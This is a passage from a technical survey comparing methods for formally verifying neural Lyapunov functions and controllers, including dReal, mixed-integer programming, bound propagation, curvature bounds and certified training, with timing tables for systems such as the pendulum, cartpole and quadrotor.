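The estimate of L_f is 1, but no finite bound exists, because the square root becomes infinitely steep at zero. The slope of f exceeds 1 in absolute value only when x is below about 0.000006. Neighbouring samples may be 0.00035 apart, so an estimate from samples will almost certainly miss this region.

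A better estimate of L_f would not be enough to repair the proof. If d is the distance between the two states, the method requires

k₁d + m ≤ V ≤ k₂d − m

at every sampled pair, for chosen constants k₁ and k₂. When the two states coincide, d is zero and no V can satisfy both inequalities. This is the same obstacle as at the resting state, where the margin also vanishes. For the motor, k₂ is 0.04 and d is at most 0.28, so V would have to be at least 0.01 and at most about 0.001. No pair of states allows this, so the reported values do not amount to a proof.

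Basu and colleagues do not give sample counts, but covering the state space at their values of r takes about 1,400 samples for the one-dimensional system and 1,300 for the motor. The decrease condition applies to pairs of states and pairs of inputs, so there are about 4 trillion combinations in the one-dimensional example.

### Sampling only where the proof needs it

Hsieh and colleagues assume that a valid L_f is given, and use it to prove stability with far fewer samples. Their V is a quadratic function, not a neural network, and their systems are in continuous time. The method divides the region into triangles, or tetrahedra in three dimensions, and measures f at the corners. For a corner y and any state x in the triangle,

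V̇(x) ≤ ∇V(x) · f(y) + |∇V(x)| L_f |x − y|.

V is known, so the method can use V's gradient at x itself. Only f needs a Lipschitz bound, and the check does not require a bound on V's second derivative.

For each triangle, dReal searches for a state where none of the corners gives a negative bound. If no such state exists, V decreases throughout the triangle. Otherwise, the method measures f at the state dReal found. If V does not decrease there, the candidate is false, and the learner proposes another. If V does decrease there, the new sample becomes a corner of smaller triangles, so samples concentrate where the margin is small. For the Van der Pol oscillator, the largest triangle was about 26 times as wide as the smallest.

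They tested the method on four systems with two state variables:

| System | Samples | Triangles | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 488 | 954 | 2 seconds | proven |
| Car steering controller | 829 | 1,621 | 8 seconds | proven |
| Path following | 9,825 | 19,628 | 25 seconds | proven |
| Inverted pendulum | 78,182 | 156,342 | 55 seconds | undecided |

The 488 samples for the oscillator are about 0.005% of the 9 million that Zhou and colleagues used. This is the best case, and the tasks differ. Zhou and colleagues had to fit an accurate model over the whole region and then train a neural V, whereas a quadratic V in two dimensions has only three parameters to learn.

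The pendulum's neural controller, from Zhou and colleagues, reacts very sharply, so L_f is about 10,000, compared with 10 to 100 for the other systems. The triangles reached the minimum size before the proof was complete. When Hsieh and colleagues gave dReal the pendulum's equations, it confirmed that the candidate was valid.

The tests also covered eight polynomial systems with two or three state variables, leaving out a ball of radius 0.1 around the origin. The method succeeded on seven of them when the region had a radius of 1 or 5, but on only four when the radius was 10. For one two-dimensional system, increasing the radius from 1 to 5 raised the number of samples from 96 to 116,843.

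These proofs have no failure probability, but they require exact measurements at the states the solver selects. Hsieh and colleagues note that putting a real machine into an arbitrary state can be costly, and that the machine may never reach some states in normal operation. The Gaussian-process method allows for noise and collects data only where the machine can safely go, but its guarantee is probabilistic.

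## Do other verifiers avoid the cost of the grid?

Other verifiers avoid the uniform grid, but the computation they need can still grow exponentially. A uniform grid has to be as fine everywhere as the most difficult state requires. With 200 points per axis, it has 40,000 points for two state variables and 64 trillion for six. Other verifiers start with one large box, or with the network's neurons, and split the problem only where a bound leaves it undecided. They often verify systems with two state variables in seconds, and two of them have verified systems with eight.

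### Interval arithmetic in dReal

dReal, which Chang, Roohi and Gao used to verify neural Lyapunov functions in 2019, is an SMT solver (short for satisfiability modulo theories). Such a solver searches for values that satisfy a list of formulas. To check the decrease condition, the user asks it for a state in the region where V̇ ≥ 0. If it proves that there is none, the condition holds.

The solver evaluates the formulas on whole boxes, using intervals in place of numbers. In the earlier example, V̇ = −2x²(1 − x²). If x ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, then x² lies between 0.04 and 0.64, and 1 − x² between 0.36 and 0.96, so V̇ lies between −1.23 and −0.03. The box therefore contains no violation, so the solver discards it after one evaluation.

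The solver can also use intervals to shrink a box without splitting it. A violation requires x⁴ ≥ x². If x ranges from 0.1 to 1.1, x² is at least 0.01, so x⁴ is at least 0.01 and x is at least 0.32. Then x² is at least 0.1, so the same step raises the lower bound on x to 0.56, and the next raises it to 0.75. The box shrinks toward the interval from 1 to 1.1, where V̇ is nonnegative. When these steps stop making progress, the solver splits the box in two and continues with each half.

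Interval arithmetic treats every occurrence of a variable as independent, which can make its ranges too wide. If the same V̇ is written as −2x² + 2x⁴, its range on the same box from 0.2 to 0.8 becomes −1.28 to 0.74, which doesn't show whether V̇ is negative there. In a neural network, each neuron feeds many neurons in the next layer, so the excess width builds up from layer to layer.

In tests by Wei and colleagues, dReal took 0.06 seconds to prove that V is positive for a pendulum when V had one hidden layer of 128 tanh neurons, and 55 seconds when it had two. With three layers, dReal had not finished after an hour. The pendulum had two state variables throughout, so the network alone caused the increase. A grid check with a fixed Lipschitz bound would have needed the same number of points in all three cases.

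In the running example, with f(x) = 0.9x and V(x) = max(|x₁|, |x₂|), intervals do no better than the grid check. Let m be the larger absolute coordinate of a cell's centre. In that cell V(f(x)) is at most 0.9(m + τ) and V(x) is at least m − τ, so

D(x) ≤ −0.1m + 1.9τ.

This is exactly what the Lipschitz bound L = 1.9 gives, because both methods bound V(f(x)) and V(x) separately.

### Mixed-integer programming splits neurons

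A mixed-integer solver splits on whether each ReLU neuron is on or off. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between −p and q, where p and q are positive. Its output z′ then satisfies four linear inequalities that involve a variable s, which must be 0 or 1:

- z′ ≥ 0 and z′ ≥ z
- z′ ≤ qs and z′ ≤ z + p(1 − s)

The constraints force z′ = z if s = 1, meaning the neuron is on, and z′ = 0 if s = 0. The solver encodes every neuron in the controller and in both copies of V this way, adds the inequality V(f(x)) − V(x) ≥ 0, and looks for a solution, which would be a counterexample. Wu and colleagues replace the 0 on the right-hand side of the inequality with −ζ, where ζ is the minimum decrease they require.

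The solver first lets every s take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. If this easier problem has no solution, the condition holds. Otherwise, the solver fixes one neuron's s at 0 and then at 1, and repeats the process for each case. In the running example, the two copies of V together contain 12 neurons, so the solver needs 12 on/off variables for the network. It finds the exact answer without a grid.

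The running example is easy because its dynamics are linear. Hongkai Dai and colleagues applied the method to neural Lyapunov functions in 2021 and, according to Wu and colleagues, represented the dynamics with a ReLU network. Wu and colleagues instead use piecewise-linear bounds, which again divide the state space into cells, with one pair of linear bounds in each.

For some systems, this division needs few cells. The pendulum's only nonlinear term is sin θ, so only the angle needs dividing. Over an interval of width w, the sine differs from the straight line between its endpoints by at most w²/8, so a hundred equal intervals approximate the sine over a full turn to within 0.0005. The division needs more cells when a nonlinear term depends on several variables. In the cartpole, a cart that balances a pole by moving sideways, the pole's acceleration depends jointly on its angle, its angular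 velocity and the force on the cart, so the cells must divide all three at once.

### Bound propagation

If s can take any value between 0 and 1, the graph of the ReLU is replaced by a triangle. The triangle's two lower edges are the graph itself, and its upper edge is the line z′ = q(z + p)/(p + q). Bound propagation starts from the same triangle but avoids the linear program. It keeps the upper edge and replaces the two lower edges with one line through the origin, with a slope between 0 and 1.

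Each neuron now lies between two linear functions of its input. Substituting these functions layer by layer gives two linear functions of the state that enclose the network's output throughout the box. Finding the largest value of a linear function on a box takes one pass over its coefficients. The tool α,β-CROWN tunes the slopes of the lower lines to tighten the bounds, and processes many boxes at once on a graphics processor (GPU). If the bound is inconclusive on a box, the tool splits the box and tries again.

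The bounds are functions of the state rather than fixed numbers, so V(f(x)) and V(x) can partly cancel. In the running example, cells away from the diagonals therefore pass at any size, as they do with local Lipschitz constants.

On a diagonal, one neuron in each copy of V can switch, and the bound becomes D(x) ≤ −0.1m + τ. The cell passes if m is more than 10τ, whereas the grid check requires more than 19τ. With the same starting cells and splitting rule as the earlier search with local Lipschitz constants, bound propagation needs about 500 cells. The earlier search needed about 700, and the uniform grid needed 40,000.

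Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, applied α,β-CROWN to discrete-time systems and also changed the condition it checks. Earlier methods required V to decrease throughout a chosen box, and then took the largest level set inside the box. Much of that work is wasted, because states in the box but outside the level set get no guarantee anyway. Yang and colleagues choose a level ρ and require every state x in the box to satisfy at least one of these:

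- V(x) ≥ ρ, or
- V decreases from x by at least a fixed fraction, and f(x) is still in the box.

The certified region is the part of the box where V is below ρ, and it may extend to the edge of the box. They illustrate this with the running example, f(x) = 0.9x on the square [−1, 1]², with V(x) = x₁² + x₂². The older approach certifies only the disc of radius 1. The new condition certifies the whole square, because every step moves the state towards the centre and so no state leaves the square.

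The new condition mattered for the 2D quadrotor, a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. Under the older condition, a gradient search found violations at every stage of training, so no candidate was worth verifying. With the new condition, Yang and colleagues trained and verified a controller. The controller was a neural network with two layers of eight neurons, but the Lyapunov function was quadratic.

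### Bound propagation in continuous time

In continuous time, the verifier has to bound ∇V(x) · f(x), which contains the derivative of every activation function in V. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling and Iterative Domain Expansion* (Li, Zhong et al., 2025) extends α,β-CROWN to handle these derivatives. The derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh², a bell-shaped curve. The tool could already bound tanh and the square separately, but combining the two gave loose bounds. The extension bounds the curve directly. Where the curve is concave, for example, it uses a tangent as the upper bound and the line between the endpoints as the lower bound.

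Li and colleagues also avoid repeated verification runs. Like Liu and colleagues, they verify that V̇ is negative wherever V lies between two levels c₁ and c₂. The system then ends up in the smaller set V ≤ c₁, provided it cannot leave through a side of the box. Yang and colleagues find the best level by bisection, which takes a full verification run for each trial value. Li and colleagues instead raise c₁ or lower c₂ during a single run, whenever they find a counterexample near that level. This only narrows the band between the levels, so boxes that have passed never need checking again.

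On six test problems with two state variables, their verifier took 3 to 4 seconds, while dReal took between 114 seconds and nearly 11 hours, or 30 to 10,000 times as long. Their verifier still outperformed dReal in higher dimensions, but it took a long time. It needed 21 hours for the cartpole, which has four state variables, and dReal returned no answer for that problem.

For the 2D quadrotor, Li and colleagues could verify only a thin band, between V = 0.2 and V = 0.20001, and the verification took 58 hours. This proves that the quadrotor never leaves the set V ≤ 0.2, but not that it comes to rest. They attribute the difficulty to the products in ∇V(x) · f(x), because a linear function approximates a product poorly when both factors vary.

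### Curvature bounds

Wei and colleagues keep the idea of evaluating a function at the centre of a box, as the grid check does, but use more information about it there. Let Φ be a function that must not be negative, such as V itself in the check that V is positive. Take a box with centre y and half-widths v₁, …, vₙ, and write |v| for the distance from the centre to a corner. For every state x in the box, the grid check uses Φ(x) ≥ Φ(y) − K|v|, where K is a Lipschitz bound on Φ. Taylor's theorem gives a different bound,

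Φ(x) ≥ Φ(y) − Σ |∂Φ/∂xᵢ(y)| vᵢ − ½H|v|²,

where H bounds the second derivative, or curvature, of Φ. The sum uses the actual slope at y, which the verifier computes from the network. The global constant H appears only in the last term, which becomes small much faster than the box does. A further version uses the second derivatives at y too, and needs a global bound only on the third. Wei and colleagues compute all three lower bounds and use the highest.

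The running example's V has kinks, so it has no finite H. But the quadratic function V(x) = x₁² + x₂² also works for f(x) = 0.9x, and gives −D(x) = 0.19(x₁² + x₂²). To certify every state outside the central square of half-width 0.1, the two bounds need very different grids:

- With the exact Lipschitz constant of D, the half-width τ must be below 0.0024, which takes about 176,000 cells.
- With the Taylor bound, τ must be below 0.025, which takes 1,600.

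Halving the width of the central square divides the smallest margin by four. This multiplies the number of cells by about 16 with the Lipschitz bound, but only by four with the Taylor bound. The cell at the origin fails at any size, as it does in the grid check.

### Why the exponent falls from n to n/2

The same effect appears in the worst-case theorems of Wei and colleagues. Their algorithm keeps upper and lower bounds on the smallest value of Φ, and splits boxes along their longest side until the two bounds differ by at most a tolerance δ. The difference on each box is K|v| with the Lipschitz bound and H|v|² with the Taylor bound. The Taylor difference is quadratic because its upper and lower bounds contain the same slope term and differ only in the remainder.

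To reach the tolerance, the boxes must therefore have a width proportional to δ with the Lipschitz bound and to √δ with the Taylor bound. The number of boxes that fill an n-dimensional region is proportional to the width raised to the power −n, so it grows as (1/δ)ⁿ in the first case and as (1/δ)^(n/2) in the second.

For a cube of volume 1, the theorem for the Taylor bound gives a number of boxes on the order of

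(nH/δ)^(n/2).

With n = 4, H = 1 and δ = 0.001, this is 4,000², or 1.6 × 10⁷. The corresponding formula for the Lipschitz bound is (√n K/δ)ⁿ. The table compares them for K = H = 1 and δ = 0.001:

| State variables | Lipschitz bound | Taylor bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 10⁶ | 2,000 |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 1.6 × 10⁷ |
| 6 | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.2 × 10¹¹ |
| 8 | 4.1 × 10²⁷ | 4.1 × 10¹⁵ |

These figures assume that the algorithm never discards a box early. In practice it discards every box with a nonnegative lower bound, so a candidate with a large margin needs far fewer boxes. Each box takes more computation with the Taylor bound, because the verifier has to compute n slopes as well as one value, but the extra work grows only linearly with n.

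Bound propagation has a similar advantage when the network is smooth, because the gap between a smooth curve and a straight line that bounds it shrinks with the square of the interval's width. At the kink of a ReLU, the gap shrinks only in proportion to the width, but this affects only the boxes in which a neuron's input changes sign.

### The decrease condition gains less

The theorem with exponent n/2 requires Φ to have a second derivative. V has one, so the theorem covers the check that V is positive. It doesn't cover the decrease condition as Wei and colleagues pose it, because that condition has kinks, where there is no second derivative. The kinks come from the ReLU controllers in their larger systems, from clipping every controller's output to the motors' limits, and from a vector length in the allowance for disturbances, which has a kink at zero.

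They therefore derive a separate bound for this condition, using Taylor expansions of V and of the dynamics but only a Lipschitz bound L_π on the controller. One term of the bound is the effect of the control input on V̇ at the centre of the box, multiplied by L_π|v|. This term shrinks only in proportion to the width of the box, as in the grid check, and L_π can be large (38 for their pendulum and 84 for their cartpole). The controller's Lipschitz constant still affects how much computation verification takes, and no theorem guarantees the smaller exponent for the condition that matters most.

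The measured times fit this. For a robot arm with eight state variables, checking that V is positive took 9 seconds, and checking that it decreases took 9.5 hours.

The algorithm can also accept a candidate without proving that Φ ≥ 0. It accepts if the lower bound is nonnegative everywhere, which is a proof. It also accepts if the upper and lower bounds come within δ of each other while the upper bound is nonnegative, which proves only that Φ ≥ −δ. For the quadrotor and the robot arm, the required rate of decrease is 10⁻⁶|x| and δ is 10⁻⁶, so V could rise slightly at states where |x| is below 1 if the algorithm stops on the second condition.

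The paper does not report how each run stopped. dReal's tolerance is safe because it can only cause a false alarm. Requiring V to fall at a rate of at least δ would make this algorithm safe too.

### Does the gain come from splitting or from curvature?

Wei and colleagues also ran their algorithm with the Lipschitz bound alone, still splitting only the boxes that need it. On the pendulum, this version verified the decrease condition in 0.17 seconds, compared with 0.71 seconds for all three bounds, because each box takes less work. In four or more dimensions, it was slower. With two-layer networks on the cartpole, it had not finished after 4 hours, while all three bounds together took 13 seconds.

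The Lipschitz version also failed on the easier check. After 4 hours it had not proved that the cartpole's V is positive, a proof that took 0.35 seconds with the curvature bounds. On the robot arm it ran out of time after 12 hours on both conditions. In these tests, the verifier needed information about slope and curvature, because splitting boxes selectively was not enough to make the Lipschitz bound work.

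### How the verifiers compare

The table gives the times that Wei and colleagues measured for verifying the decrease condition. V always has one hidden layer of 128 tanh neurons, which they call a two-layer network. The two columns on the right show their own algorithm.

| System | State variables | dReal | α,β-CROWN | Wei, CPU | Wei, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 989 s in the runs that finished | 4.4 s | 0.8 s | 0.7 s |
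| Path following | 2 | 3.8 s | numerical failure | 1.5 s | 1.9 s |
| Third-order system | 3 | 107 s in the run that finished | numerical failure | 1.7 s | 1.3 s |
| Cartpole | 4 | over 4 h | numerical failure | 89 s | 13 s |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | over 6 h | numerical failure | 1.9 h | 506 s |
| Robot arm | 8 | over 12 h | internal error | over 12 h | 9.5 h |

Wei and colleagues ran the rival tools themselves, so the rivals' own papers are a useful check on their results. In Wei and colleagues' tests, dReal timed out in two of four runs on the pendulum and three of four on the third-order system, but solved the path-following problem in a few seconds. These times are plausible because Li and colleagues, who were also comparing dReal with their own verifier, report that it took 1,480 and 1,709 seconds on two versions of the pendulum.

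The results for α,β-CROWN are less informative because "numerical failure" means that the tool's bounds came out as NaN, a code for an undefined number. These entries don't measure its speed. Li and colleagues verified a continuous-time cartpole with the tool after adding their bounds for derivatives. Wei and colleagues cite the tool's 2021 description and Yang and colleagues' discrete-time work, but not this extension, so they may have tested a version without it.

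α,β-CROWN succeeded on all six systems at the simpler check that V is positive. It took 11 seconds for the robot arm, close to the 9 seconds for Wei and colleagues' method, although they gave α,β-CROWN a slightly easier problem. Its times for the two-dimensional systems may be mostly overhead, since Yang and colleagues found that startup took up most of the 11 seconds it needed for a pendulum.

The verification times in different papers also refer to regions of very different sizes. Wei and colleagues took 13 seconds to verify their cartpole on a region with a volume of about 0.5, measured in metres, radians and seconds. Li and colleagues took 21 hours, but their region has a volume of about 306 in the same units. The cartpoles also differ in mass and in the force available to the controller.

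The same is true for the quadrotor. Yang and colleagues needed 1.1 hours, compared with 506 seconds for Wei and colleagues, but they searched a box with almost 1,900 times the volume. They also used a quadratic V and a discrete-time model, so they checked different conditions.

### Mixed-integer programming against bound propagation

A fairer test is to run two verifiers on the same networks. Yang and colleagues did this with networks trained by Wu and colleagues' code:

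| System | State variables | Mixed-integer (Wu) | Bound propagation (Yang) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 7.8 s | 11.3 s |
| Path tracking | 2 | 13.3 s | 11.7 s |
| Cartpole | 4 | 448 s | 129 s |
| PVTOL | 6 | 1,935 s | 217 s |

PVTOL is a simplified aircraft that takes off vertically and moves in two dimensions. Bound propagation was about as fast as the mixed-integer solver on the small systems and nine times as fast on the largest. Some of the speedup may be due to hardware, since bound propagation makes good use of a GPU.

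Neither method's result in the last row is a complete proof. Wu and colleagues meant to leave out only the states whose largest coordinate is below 0.1 in absolute value. Yang and colleagues discovered that the code used the smallest coordinate instead, so it skipped every state with any coordinate below 0.1 in absolute value. Those states fill 47% of the six-dimensional cube, while the intended gap was one millionth of it. Yang and colleagues used the same reduced region to keep the comparison fair. When Wu and colleagues corrected the code, training on this system no longer succeeded.

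Li and colleagues found a similar error in the code of Chang, Roohi and Gao. A vehicle on a circular path has to keep steering even when it is exactly on course, but the code forced the controller's output to zero there. The intended resting state was therefore not a resting state, and the proof did not apply to it. A sound verifier can't detect either mistake, because it proves only the statement the user gives it.

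### Which costs remain exponential?

Other verifiers avoid some of the computation that the grid requires. They use small boxes only where the margin is small. Bound propagation preserves much of the cancellation between V(f(x)) and V(x), and curvature bounds reduce the computation needed to verify a small margin.

A loose Lipschitz bound also adds less to the running time, though it still has an effect. When Wei and colleagues doubled the cap on the Lipschitz constant of V from 0.5 to 1, the time for the robot arm rose from 5.1 to 9.5 hours. Running on a GPU made their algorithm about 7 times as fast on the cartpole and 14 times as fast on the quadrotor, but this only divides the total time by a constant.

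The number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of state variables, even if a verifier checks only the difficult states. These typically lie close to a surface, such as the edge of the neighbourhood left out around the origin, and a surface in an n-dimensional state space has n − 1 dimensions. Covering one face of a cube with boxes a tenth as wide as the face takes 10 boxes in two dimensions, 100,000 in six and 10 million in eight.

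Mixed-integer programming can avoid the growth of the grid when the dynamics are piecewise linear, but its worst-case running time is exponential in the number of neurons. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, so no general method is likely to avoid both kinds of growth.

Yang and colleagues reached eight dimensions in a different way from Wei and colleagues. Their quadrotor has to estimate its state from six laser distance readings, so the verifier has to cover four state variables and four estimation errors. Verification took 8.9 hours. V was again quadratic, and the controller and the estimator each had only 16 hidden neurons.

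Wei and colleagues' robot arm took 68 times as long as their quadrotor, which has two fewer state variables. If every two additional variables multiplied the time by the same factor, a system with ten variables would take about a month and one with twelve would take about five years. This is only a rough guide, because the robot arm and quadrotor also differ in other ways.

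## Can a network be trained so that it is easier to verify?

A network can be trained to be easier to verify by limiting how steep V is, requiring a larger margin, or directly reducing the bounds the verifier computes. Training on the verifier's bounds cut the verification time for a quadrotor with six state variables from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds, and the certified region grew. A designer can also build V as a sum of functions of a few variables each. This keeps the network small, but doesn't by itself reduce the computation needed to check the decrease condition.

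### Layers with a fixed Lipschitz bound

The Lipschitz constant of an ordinary network changes at every training step, and the verifier has to bound it afterwards. A Lipschitz network is built so that its constant is at most γ, a bound the designer chooses in advance. Wei and colleagues build both V and the controller this way. They multiply the input by √γ, pass it through layers that never increase the Euclidean distance between two inputs, and multiply the output by √γ. This guarantees the bound for any weights.

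Each hidden layer computes Uσ(Wh + b) from its input h, where the slope of the activation σ lies between 0 and 1. Wei and colleagues compare three rules for the matrices U and W:

- **Spectral normalisation** divides a freely trained matrix by its spectral norm, the most it can stretch any vector, and uses the result as W. U is the identity.
- **Orthogonal layers** require WᵀW = I or WWᵀ = I, and U is again the identity. The Cayley transform, which turns any antisymmetric matrix S into the orthogonal matrix (I + S)⁻¹(I − S), lets gradient descent change the entries of S freely.
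- **Sandwich layers** set U = √2AᵀΨ and W = √2Ψ⁻¹B, where Ψ is a positive diagonal matrix and AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I.

The sandwich rule works for the same reason as LipSDP. Let d be a change in the layer's input, w the resulting change in the output of σ, and q = √2BᵀΨw. The limits on the slope of σ give |Ψw|² ≤ q · d. The layer's output changes by √2AᵀΨw, and the squared length of this change is

2|Ψw|² − |q|² ≤ 2q · d − |q|² = |d|² − |d − q|² ≤ |d|².

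Spectral normalisation and orthogonal layers limit each matrix separately, so they exclude some functions that satisfy the Lipschitz bound. For example, |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but a spectrally normalised ReLU network with γ = 1 cannot represent it, because any ReLU network that represents |x| has a layer product above 1. A sandwich layer can represent |x|, because its rule allows W to have the entries 1 and −1 and U to have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). The layer's two outputs are then ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|, and 0.

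Losing these functions can shrink the certified region. On the pendulum, the certified region covered 59.5% of the state space with spectral normalisation, 61.3% with orthogonal layers and 73.8% with sandwich layers. On the cartpole, it covered between 5.3% and 5.4% with all three methods.

The controller needs a looser Lipschitz bound than V. V remains valid when rescaled, but a controller that reacts too weakly may fail to stabilise the system. Wei and colleagues set the controller's bound at or slightly above the spectral norm of the LQR controller's weights. For the pendulum, the controller's bound is 38 and V's is 1.

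### What does a smaller bound on V save?

Wei and colleagues varied the bound γ on V and measured how long their verifier took on a GPU to check the decrease condition:

| System | State variables | γ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 4 | 1 | 11.1 s |
| | | 2 | 14.7 s |
| | | 4 | 17.6 s |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 0.5 | 293 s |
| | | 1 | 506 s |
| Robot arm | 8 | 0.5 | 5.1 h |
| | | 1 | 9.5 h |

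For the three systems with two or three state variables, quadrupling γ made almost no difference on the GPU. Every run succeeded, with four random seeds for each setting. But Wei and colleagues do not report the certified region for each γ, so the faster runs may have certified smaller regions.

Part of the saving may come from the verifier's tolerance, δ = 10⁻⁶. Dividing V by ten also divides the gap between the verifier's upper and lower bounds by ten, so the gap falls below δ after fewer splits. But an error of δ is then ten times as large relative to V, and Wei and colleagues warn that this kind of speedup comes only from a loss of relative precision.

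A smaller γ also restricts the shape of V, which can actually make V easier to verify. Because the network multiplies both its input and its output by √γ, the bound on V's slope is proportional to γ and the bound on its second derivative is proportional to γ^(3/2). Halving γ divides the first bound by 2 and the second by about 2.8, so V has to bend more gently relative to its slope.

If γ is very small, V becomes so flat that its gradients almost vanish, which makes the network hard to train. A small γ also limits how fast V can fall. In continuous time, V falls at a rate of at most γ|f(x)|, so it cannot meet a fixed rate of decrease set by the training loss where the system moves too slowly.

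### Asking for a margin

Wei and colleagues add a constant to the decrease term of their loss, which forces V to fall faster than the condition requires. They leave out samples near the origin, where no V can provide a fixed margin. They recommend starting with a large constant and reducing it gradually.

As in the grid check, if the decrease condition holds at the samples by a large enough margin, a Lipschitz bound proves that it also holds between them. In *Data-Driven Stability and Optimality Certificates for Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, Montenegro, Leudo and Sanfelice extend this approach to hybrid systems, whose state changes continuously at some times and jumps at others, as a bouncing ball's does. V must decrease both during the continuous motion and at each jump. If several next states are possible, it must decrease for all of them. This proves stability in a practical sense.

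There is a limit to what a larger margin can achieve. In one step, V can fall by at most L_V|y − f(y)|, because the state moves only from y to f(y). The grid check requires a fall of more than L_V(L_f + 1)τ. Dividing by L_V gives

τ < |y − f(y)| / (L_f + 1),

which does not depend on V. In the running example, f(x) = 0.9x, the function V(x) = max(|x₁|, |x₂|) already reaches this limit. No other V would pass the check with fewer than about 200 grid points per axis.

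Changing the controller can help more. If the closed-loop system were f(x) = 0.5x, the state would move further at each step and L_f would be smaller. The hardest grid points to verify are again those where V is 0.1 − τ, so the limit becomes τ < 0.5(0.1 − τ)/1.5, or τ < 0.025. Verifying the same V would then take only about 40 grid points per axis, or 1,600 in total instead of 40,000. This reduction is a reason to train V and the controller together.

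### Training on the verifier's bounds

A loss computed only at sampled states doesn't measure how tight the verifier's bounds are. Interval arithmetic can succeed on one form of an expression and fail on an equivalent one, as it did with −2x²(1 − x²). Similarly, a verifier can succeed on one network and fail on another with the same loss.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, therefore train on boxes as well as states. They use Yang and colleagues' discrete-time condition, which requires a decrease only where V < ρ. A function g(x) measures the violation and is positive only where the condition fails. For each small box, bound propagation computes an upper bound ḡ on g. The loss for the box is

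max(0, ḡ + ε) + λ max(0, g(x′) + ε),

where x′ is the worst state that a gradient search finds in the box, ε is a small margin and λ is a weight. Bound propagation consists of differentiable operations, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to lower ḡ itself. Another term in the loss rewards a large region. Without it, training could make V exceed ρ almost everywhere and certify almost nothing.

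A single box around the whole region would give a useless bound, so training starts with a coarse grid of boxes. After each pass through the data, it splits every box with a positive ḡ in two, along the axis that gives the lowest loss. For the 2D quadrotor, the number of boxes grew from 46,000 to 29 million. On every system tested, at least 94% of the final boxes passed. α,β-CROWN can start from the boxes saved during training instead of from one large box, and it split the remaining boxes until they passed too.

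The table compares the results with those of earlier work that trained on counterexamples. The earlier figures are from Yang and colleagues, except those for the cartpole, which are from Wu and colleagues. Region sizes are volumes in the units of the state variables.

| System | State variables | Earlier time | Earlier region | New time, one box | New time, saved boxes | New region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
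| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 33 s | 239 | 12.4 s | 1.8 s | 505 |
| Path tracking | 2 | 39 s | 18.3 | 19.2 s | 3.0 s | 20.8 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 132 s | 0.037 | 68 s | 2.7 s | 1.35 |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h | 3.29 | 144 s | 49 s | 54.4 |
| 2D quadrotor, estimated state | 8 | 8.9 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | over 12 h | 0.8 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

Shi and colleagues also trained and verified a controller for PVTOL, the system on which Wu and colleagues' corrected code had failed. Verification took 16 seconds with the saved boxes.

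On the six-variable quadrotor, verification takes only 144 seconds even when it starts from one box, so most of the speedup comes from the training itself. On the eight-variable version, verification finished only with the saved boxes. Part of the work has moved into training, which took 1.5 hours for the six-variable system and 2 hours for the eight-variable one. Shi and colleagues report that their method often takes longer to train than Yang and colleagues', but that its total time on the eight-variable system is the lowest.

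Volume ratios make the growth of the regions look larger than it is. The last region has 164 times its previous volume, but in eight dimensions this corresponds to about 1.9 times the width in each direction. Extra dimensions also still require much more computation. The verifier had to visit 2.7 billion boxes for this system, and Shi and colleagues list the low dimension of the systems they studied as a limitation of their work.

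### Sums of functions of a few variables

In general, the size of network needed to approximate a function grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For a function with p continuous derivatives in n variables, an error of at most ε takes on the order of (1/ε)^(n/p) neurons. Sperl, Mysliwitz and Grüne, in *On the Existence and Neural Network Representation of Separable Control Lyapunov Functions*, avoid this growth for functions of the form

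V(x) = V₁(z₁) + … + Vₛ(zₛ),

where each zⱼ is a separate group of at most d state variables. A network can give each group its own block of neurons. The total is then on the order of nd + n(n/ε)^(d/p), which is polynomial in n if d and p are fixed. With n = 10, d = p = 2 and ε = 0.01, and leaving out constant factors, the general formula gives 10¹⁰ neurons and the separable one about 10,000. Grüne had proved an earlier version of this result in 2021.

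Not every stable system has a separable Lyapunov function. Sperl and colleagues give a sufficient condition based on how the subsystems influence one another. Each subsystem must have a function Vⱼ that satisfies

V̇ⱼ ≤ −αⱼ(Vⱼ) + Σ γᵢⱼ(Vᵢ),

where αⱼ and γᵢⱼ are increasing functions. The sum covers the other subsystems and limits how strongly they can push Vⱼ up. In addition, every closed loop of influence must contain an active subsystem, meaning one whose controller can make Vⱼ fall as steeply as desired without increasing the γᵢⱼ. For example, in the system

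ẋ₁ = x₃ + u, ẋ₂ = x₁ − x₂ + x₁², ẋ₃ = x₂ − x₃,

the three variables form one loop, and the control input u makes the first subsystem active. A sum of three one-variable functions therefore works. If the last two equations become ẋ₂ = x₁ − x₂ + x₂² and ẋ₃ = x₂ + x₃, no such sum exists in these coordinates. One does exist near the origin after a linear change of coordinates, which the network's first layer can learn.

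A separable V makes it easier to check that V is positive, because the verifier can check each Vⱼ separately in at most d dimensions. The decrease condition is harder to check because V̇ is the sum of the terms ∇Vⱼ(zⱼ) · fⱼ(x), and each fⱼ may depend on the variables of other subsystems. In that case V̇ is not separable, and a general verifier still has to search all n dimensions. Sperl and colleagues acknowledge this and say only that separability might help to divide up the verification.

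Their experiments do not test verification. They trained a network for a system with ten state variables in 470 seconds. Its largest loss on 200,000 new samples was 0.093, and they state that it has no formal guarantee. They repeated the training with 2 to 16 variables, and the number of neurons needed to bring the average loss below 10⁻⁴ grew almost linearly. A network can meet that threshold and still violate the decrease condition at some states.

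### Verifying subsystems separately

To avoid the search in n dimensions, a verifier can check an inequality for each subsystem and then a condition on the coupling between them. Suppose two copies of a one-dimensional version of the running example influence each other:

x₁ becomes 0.9x₁ + ax₂, and x₂ becomes 0.9x₂ + bx₁.

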